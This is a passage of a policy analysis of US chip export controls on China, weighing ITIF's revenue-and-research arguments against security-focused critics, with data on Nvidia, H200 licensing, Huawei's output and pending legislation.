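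Allen attributes the strong sales mainly to stockpiling. Chinese chipmakers expected tighter rules every year, so they bought machines early. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another equipment maker, said that Chinese customers would probably soon buy less because they were still struggling to "digest" the machines they had. Some of the strong sales therefore replaced later ones, so growth up to 2024 doesn't show that the controls cost firms nothing.

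Trade data seem at first to show heavy backfilling. Bonnet and colleagues found no significant change in American equipment exports to China, while those from the other economies rose by 66 percent, or about $11 billion a year. Exports rose by 139 percent from the European Union, 94 percent from Singapore and 65 percent from Japan, but fell by 38 percent from Taiwan. With a stricter adjustment for changes in Chinese demand, the overall rise is about 37 percent.

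Much of this business may not have been taken from American firms. ASML's lithography machines do a different job from the deposition, etching and inspection tools that the three American companies specialise in, so a Chinese factory that orders more of them isn't replacing American machines. Japan is a better test, because Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam. Some of the exports from Singapore are probably American products. KLA and Applied Materials both manufacture there, and Lam's largest plant is in Malaysia.

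Allen's figures show that American firms now ship more of their China-bound equipment from other countries. In 2016 the three companies' equipment sales in China were 1.1 times the value of all such equipment exported from the United States to China. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1, which implies that about two-thirds of the sales were shipped from other countries. Industry sources told Allen that firms began doing this to legally avoid controls that applied only to goods shipped from the United States. A firm can therefore keep its revenue under a control while its factory jobs move abroad, so jobs and sales do not have to fall in the fixed proportion assumed in ITIF's model.

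American firms may still have sold less than they would have without the controls. Chinese demand for equipment surged in late 2023 and early 2024, and Bonnet and colleagues find that exporters in the United States lost market share in China while European ones gained it. Offshore shipping explains part of that shift. The rest could be sales that the rules kept American firms from making. Chinese buyers probably also rushed orders to the Netherlands and Japan because they feared future controls there, which would make the foreign gains partly temporary.

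Chinese toolmakers are a slower threat. They supplied 9.6 percent of the equipment that customers in China bought in 2023, by Allen's figures, or 15 percent according to the research firm Bernstein, and almost all of it was for older kinds of chip. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast from 2015, and growth slowed somewhat after 2021, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the controls created the industry. But fear of controls did change what customers wanted. In 2019, before any significant American control applied to it, the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain. The campaign occupied more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers.

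Allen concludes that the controls changed where toolmakers sell advanced machines without reducing total demand for them. If China cannot make an advanced chip, a factory in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States makes it and buys the tools. ASML's finance chief said in 2024 that the company forecasts sales from world demand for silicon wafers, and that it matters little which country produces them. This is a good reply to the first step of Ezell's argument for advanced tools. It works less well for machines that make older chips, because China is building most of the new factories for those, and a toolmaker that loses those sales has few other buyers. Allen also warns that "half measures" bring nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls, including Chinese investment in substitutes, with few of the benefits. Ezell accepts controls on equipment, but he still has to answer that objection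 because he prefers narrow controls.

### Nvidia's growth without China

Nvidia has lost almost all of its Chinese AI chip business, but its total sales have risen sharply. In the quarter to October 2025, its data-centre chip sales to China were essentially nil, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). TrendForce's *NVIDIA Posts Record Q3 on Blackwell Ultra, Eyes Strong Q4* put sales of the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, at about $50 million, less than 0.1% of the quarter's $57 billion in revenue. American licensing rules and Chinese limits on purchases both contributed to the collapse. Earlier that year, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and supply commitments it could no longer use. The charge equalled about a third of its research spending over the first nine months of the financial year.

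Nvidia's research spending still rose over those nine months, to $13.0 billion from $9.2 billion a year earlier, according to the copy of its quarterly filing published by Equibles. By the quarter to October 2026, its revenue had doubled again to $115.8 billion. Wraight (2026), in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*, reported that the company forecast $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming no revenue from China.

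In Nvidia's accounts for the nine months to October 2025, revenue was $56.6 billion higher than a year before and research spending was $3.8 billion higher, or about 7 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. As a share of revenue, research spending fell from 10.1 to 8.8 percent. ITIF's model assumes that firms cut research by almost 18 cents for every dollar of lost sales. That rate is an industry average and looks far too high for Nvidia, the industry's largest firm.

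By a rough calculation, Nvidia would have sold about $37 billion more in the quarter to October 2026 if China had provided 24 percent of its revenue, the share that ITIF's figures imply for American chip firms in 2024. At 7 cents per dollar of sales, it would have spent roughly $2.4 billion more on research. That is large relative to its total operating expenses of $9.2 billion, which include research. But Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same quarter, more than ten times the cost of the extra research, so it could have paid for that research without selling anything to China.

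Lack of money therefore does not limit Nvidia's research. Losing the Chinese market could still reduce it, because a new design is worth more to a firm that can sell it to more customers. Some projects might be profitable only with sales to China, however much cash the company has. Firms outside the boom are more exposed. For a supplier that depends on bank loans, lost sales could lead fairly directly to less research because of the tighter lending that Crosignani and colleagues measured.

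The boom may even have kept Nvidia from losing many sales overall. Its chips for cloud companies were sold out in late 2025, so it could replace sales to China with sales to other buyers, provided that the same factory capacity could produce what those buyers wanted. Losing China would then reduce Nvidia's sales only when supply catches up with demand elsewhere. By that time, Chinese firms would have had several years to win the customers Nvidia could no longer supply.

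## Does the argument hold for the chips used in AI?

Ezell's argument is weaker for AI chips than for most others. Foreign rivals can take few of the lost sales, because no supplier outside the United States yet makes comparable chips in large numbers. Supporters of these controls also accept the lost sales because they want to limit China's compute, the computing power available for training and running AI systems. A sale to China works against that goal, however much research it funds.

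Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, set out the reasoning for chip controls in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025). He believes that China matches or beats the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, and trails only in hardware. The computing power needed for a leading training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a country short of chips falls further behind. The October 2022 controls were based on the same idea. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) quotes the historian Chris Miller, who says "the real cause" was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI.

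### What Washington allowed and what China bought

Nvidia earned between $12 billion and $15 billion from its H20 chip in China in 2024, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). The Commerce Department blocked sales of the chip to China in April 2025, then said in July that it would license them. Chinese authorities told AI companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it.

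In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which by McGuire's figures has over six times the H20's processing power. Under a Commerce Department rule issued in January 2026, officials now decide case by case whether to allow exports of chips up to the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Exports to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that this cap would permit between 787,000 and one million H200s. Sellers must also certify that the exports won't reduce supply to American customers. The government takes 25 percent of the price through a tariff it announced in January, so the chips travel from Taiwan to China through the United States.

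Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by January, but their government delayed the sales. Customs officials told agents that month that the chips were "not permitted" to enter, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*. By mid-May no Chinese company had bought one. In July Jeffrey Kessler, an American commerce official, said that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Their American licences reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips per company, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

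In the quarter to late July, H200s shipped to China brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion of data-centre revenue, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). In the quarter to October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. It has since stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At the $27,000 per chip that Chinese buyers were reportedly offered, $2.4 billion pays for about 90,000 H200s. Adding the earlier quarter brings the total to at most about 120,000, roughly an eighth of what the cap might allow.

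The $2.4 billion was only about 2 percent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter. The chips matter much more to China. IFP estimates that a million H200s would give Chinese AI labs about four times the computing power that China could manufacture in 2026. By that estimate, 90,000 would provide more than a third of a year's Chinese output. Ezell focuses on the revenue from the chips, while McGuire focuses on the computing power they would give China.

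Beijing has turned down chips that Chinese companies want. McGuire thought its refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. That looks less likely now, since Washington approved a much better chip and China still bought few, though Beijing may be holding out for something better still. Brookings has a more convincing explanation, comparing the policy with China's long exclusion of Visa and Mastercard while UnionPay, a domestic card network, caught up. Chinese officials also saw from the H20 episode that Washington could withdraw a chip as soon as Chinese companies had learned to use it.

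This counts both for and against Ezell. If Beijing will block the sales anyway, an American control costs firms little revenue. But if earlier American controls helped persuade Beijing to block the sales, those controls keep costing firms revenue after Washington lifts them. Ezell recommends that the government remove a control when the American lead ends, which assumes that firms will still be able to sell to their former customers.

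### ITIF's case for selling

In *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (December 2025), ITIF argued that selling the H200 to China would fund research on the next generation of American chips and take revenue from Chinese competitors. The sales would also keep Chinese developers on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Huawei's chips use a rival platform, CANN, and developers who leave CUDA may not come back because switching is slow and expensive. ITIF opposed the 25 percent charge because it wanted American chipmakers to have that money for research. In a January 2026 statement, Ezell credited the tariff with "restraint".

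ITIF also argued that the sales carried little risk. The H200's design family dates from 2022, and China already had about a quarter of the world's data-centre computing capacity, some of it surplus. Yet ITIF cited "strong demand" for H200s among Chinese companies in the same commentary. China could have both surplus capacity and strong demand if the surplus consists largely of weaker chips or is in the wrong places. But then the H200 would supply something China lacks, and selling it would be riskier than ITIF suggests.

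In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (June 2026), Daniel Castro, who directs ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, says Huawei has benefited most from the controls because it has expanded research and production while protected from foreign competition. He accepts that the controls have delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to use worse chips. But he says that "delays are not the same as strategic success", and that companies won't build on technology that the next administration may take away.

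Castro says the controls helped convince Chinese officials and firms that self-sufficiency was "no longer optional", while Ezell calls it a "canard" that they drove China to build a chip industry and sees only some evidence that they added urgency. Both could be right if the controls sped up a programme that already existed. Castro doesn't estimate how much of Huawei's progress would have happened without them. The research response to the 2007 American rule suggests that controls can have the effect Castro describes, but David Feith, a former National Security Council official, gives a reason for caution. In *AI and the American Dream* (2026), he told a Senate committee that China had also built up its solar, battery and high-speed rail industries, which never faced comparable American controls.

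The author's note on Castro's June article describes ITIF's supporters as "corporations, charitable foundations and individual contributors" without naming them, so readers can't tell from the note whether Nvidia or any other chip company is a donor. Brookings, which also wants looser controls, names Google as an unrestricted donor beneath its June commentary.

### Can Huawei take over the sales?

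McGuire estimates that Huawei makes only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia. In his aggressive case, Huawei produces 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. The 2025 figure is double the highest public estimate. Even so, the computing power Huawei produces falls from about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia is also expanding production and its chips are improving faster. In the median case, Huawei starts at under 3 percent of Nvidia's total and falls to 1 percent by 2027. McGuire attributes this largely to the controls on chipmaking equipment, which have kept SMIC at the 7 nanometre generation.

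Other 2026 estimates are similar or lower. Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that puts Huawei at 1 to 2 percent of American output. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* puts it below 1 percent, even with 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips.

ITIF replies that comparing single chips misses Huawei's strategy, which is to connect many weaker chips into one large system. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips to compete with an Nvidia system that links 72. But this approach needs more chips, and Huawei is short of them. McGuire calculates that even in his aggressive case, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 comparable ones. The longer term is less certain, because Huawei is working on a stacked chip design that it says would match TSMC's 1.4 nanometre generation by 2031. Brookings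 notes that Chinese factories could build this design without the most advanced lithography machines.

If factory capacity limits Huawei, it can sell nearly every chip it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market. Competition might lower Huawei's prices and therefore its research budget, but a ban on Nvidia adds little to Huawei's sales for now. The software argument is stronger, because developers could move to Huawei's platform years before Huawei can supply all of them.

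A control on the H200 is easier to defend by Ezell's own standard. In his 2020 report, he accepted controls on an emerging technology while the United States was its only source, and McGuire expects no Huawei chip to beat the H200 until the end of 2027. China also struggles to make a substitute partly because of the equipment controls that Ezell supports. The better those controls work, the fewer sales Chinese rivals gain from a chip ban.

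### Would the chips go to American buyers instead?

IFP argues that when chips are scarce, making them for China means making fewer for Americans. TSMC said in late 2025 that demand for its 3 nanometre production was three times its capacity, and the three main suppliers of memory for AI chips had sold out for 2026. The H200 uses the same memory stacks as the B200, a newer and more powerful Nvidia chip. IFP estimates that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s. For each H200 exported, the United States would then lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained.

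A ban on newly made H200s would therefore cost Nvidia little revenue. But the argument doesn't apply well to chips already in stock. IFP put Nvidia's stock at about 950,000 H200s in March 2026. Other customers had largely stopped buying that chip family, with sales falling from 791,000 chips in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. At $27,000 each, the stock would be worth about $26 billion in China. Nvidia might not find other buyers at that price, so a ban could cost it a large one-time sum even during a shortage.

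Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, rejects the diversion argument in CSIS's commentary. He says the H200 and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest platform, use different manufacturing processes, packaging and memory, so Nvidia can't practically shift production between them. These differences don't rebut the comparison with the B200. Even for Vera Rubin, IFP says TSMC's processes share 85 to 90 percent of their tools, and it cites reports that Nvidia moved capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin in March. Howell himself writes that Nvidia is giving the newer chips priority. The diversion argument is therefore sound for new production while the shortage lasts.

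### Security and revenue

Feith thinks security should come before revenue. AI helps governments target individuals in war and monitor or coerce their own citizens, and he cites Anthropic's Mythos model as a warning of what AI could do in cyberattacks. "We would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union," he told the senators. ITIF puts the loss from complete decoupling at $77 billion a year. Congress could use that figure to judge the cost of the policy, but it would not refute Feith's argument.

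He also argues that chip sales that strengthen Chinese AI companies could help them take business around the world from American firms that sell cloud services, AI models and applications. McGuire adds that Chinese cloud companies run few large AI data centres abroad because they lack the chips. Neither puts a dollar figure on these losses, but a full account of American revenue would have to include them, and Ezell's covers only the chip industry.

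One reply is that the security case depends on AI progressing quickly. Brookings argued in February 2026 that strict controls make sense if superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental work, is close, because a delay of a few years could then decide the contest. It thought progress had reached a plateau and supported the H200 decision. Events since then have undercut the idea of a plateau. By December, Rhodium Group, a research firm, judged that AI systems able to build their own successors without human help "may be nearing". Brookings's reasoning about superintelligence still holds, but with AI advancing quickly it now favours the controls.

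### Ezell among the camps

The dispute has roughly three camps. McGuire and Feith want to deny China advanced AI chips as widely as possible. Castro and Howell would let American firms sell more freely. In 2024, Ezell took a position between them, favoring strict controls on a few technologies, mainly chipmaking equipment, and agreed with allies where possible.

ITIF (2025) took a similar view of equipment, praising the Biden administration for bringing Japan and the Netherlands into the controls, but it opposed blanket restrictions on chips. Charles Wessner (2026) also takes a position close to Ezell's. His CSIS report, *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, finds that controls can delay China but "cannot secure lasting U.S. leadership", and recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation.

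Feith and Ezell agree more on equipment. Feith says it may be the most important export control issue, and he complains that Dutch and Japanese suppliers are undercutting American toolmakers. Ezell makes the same complaint about unilateral controls. Feith supports the MATCH Act, a bill that would press allies to align their equipment controls and, if they refuse, use American powers such as the Foreign Direct Product Rule. Ezell's group of cooperating countries relies on their consent, so the two differ mainly over what Washington should do when an ally refuses.

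### Megaspeed, the November rule and three bills

In November 2026 the dispute shifted to chips that Chinese companies obtain or use through other countries. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, reportedly bought about $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware. American authorities suspected it of helping Chinese customers get around the controls, according to *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* (Castro, 2026). Officials reportedly found Nvidia equipment still in boxes during a 2024 inspection in Malaysia. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, says it is cooperating with American inspections and has commissioned a US law firm to review its inventory and compliance. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

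Smuggling complicates the estimates of lost revenue. Feith cites an independent estimate that smugglers brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips through 2025. Someone bought those chips from Nvidia or its distributors, so some revenue that looks lost in China probably appears as sales elsewhere. Better enforcement would then cost American firms those sales, at least until other customers bought the chips. Smuggling also makes it harder to meet Ezell's 2026 test, because officials can't be sure China has no other source.

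Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing any. In mid-November the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued a rule on this practice. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. They also need one to supply these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American-owned customers. The rule puts some sales outside China at risk. It may also drive Chinese developers off CUDA, which many of them could previously keep using by renting chips abroad.

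Congress is considering three bills that would go further or make such limits harder to reverse:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would require licences for certain advanced chips going to countries of concern. Congress would get advance notice of sales and could block them by joint resolution.
- The Chip Security Act would require security mechanisms that help to detect chips diverted to unauthorised countries or users.
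- The Remote Access Security Act would extend export control law to computing power that foreign customers rent through the cloud.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a range of export control bills in April, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). In mid-November, Castro still described these three as proposals. He accepts that remote access is a legitimate concern but prefers targeted enforcement. He warns that a broad cloud law would burden legitimate services, and that votes in Congress would make even lawful sales uncertain. Feith wants all three passed. He argues for the remote access bill because China gets most of the strategic benefit even when the chip stays abroad.

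Rhodium Group's note, published on 2 December, estimates how the choice would affect the American lead by comparing the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms. In one scenario, Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the other, Washington enforces the controls strictly and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives the lead in 2030.

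| | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese production would grow at the same rate under either policy, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead. If strict enforcement makes production grow quickly, as Castro's argument implies, the American lead in 2030 is five times under either policy, and American firms have given up the sales. Even then, strict enforcement would widen the lead in the years before 2030, to 12 times in 2027 compared with 7 times with deals. Those years matter most to people who expect AI to start improving itself soon. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies, in which Washington commits to neither because it fears Chinese retaliation, while Beijing keeps building its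 own chip industry.
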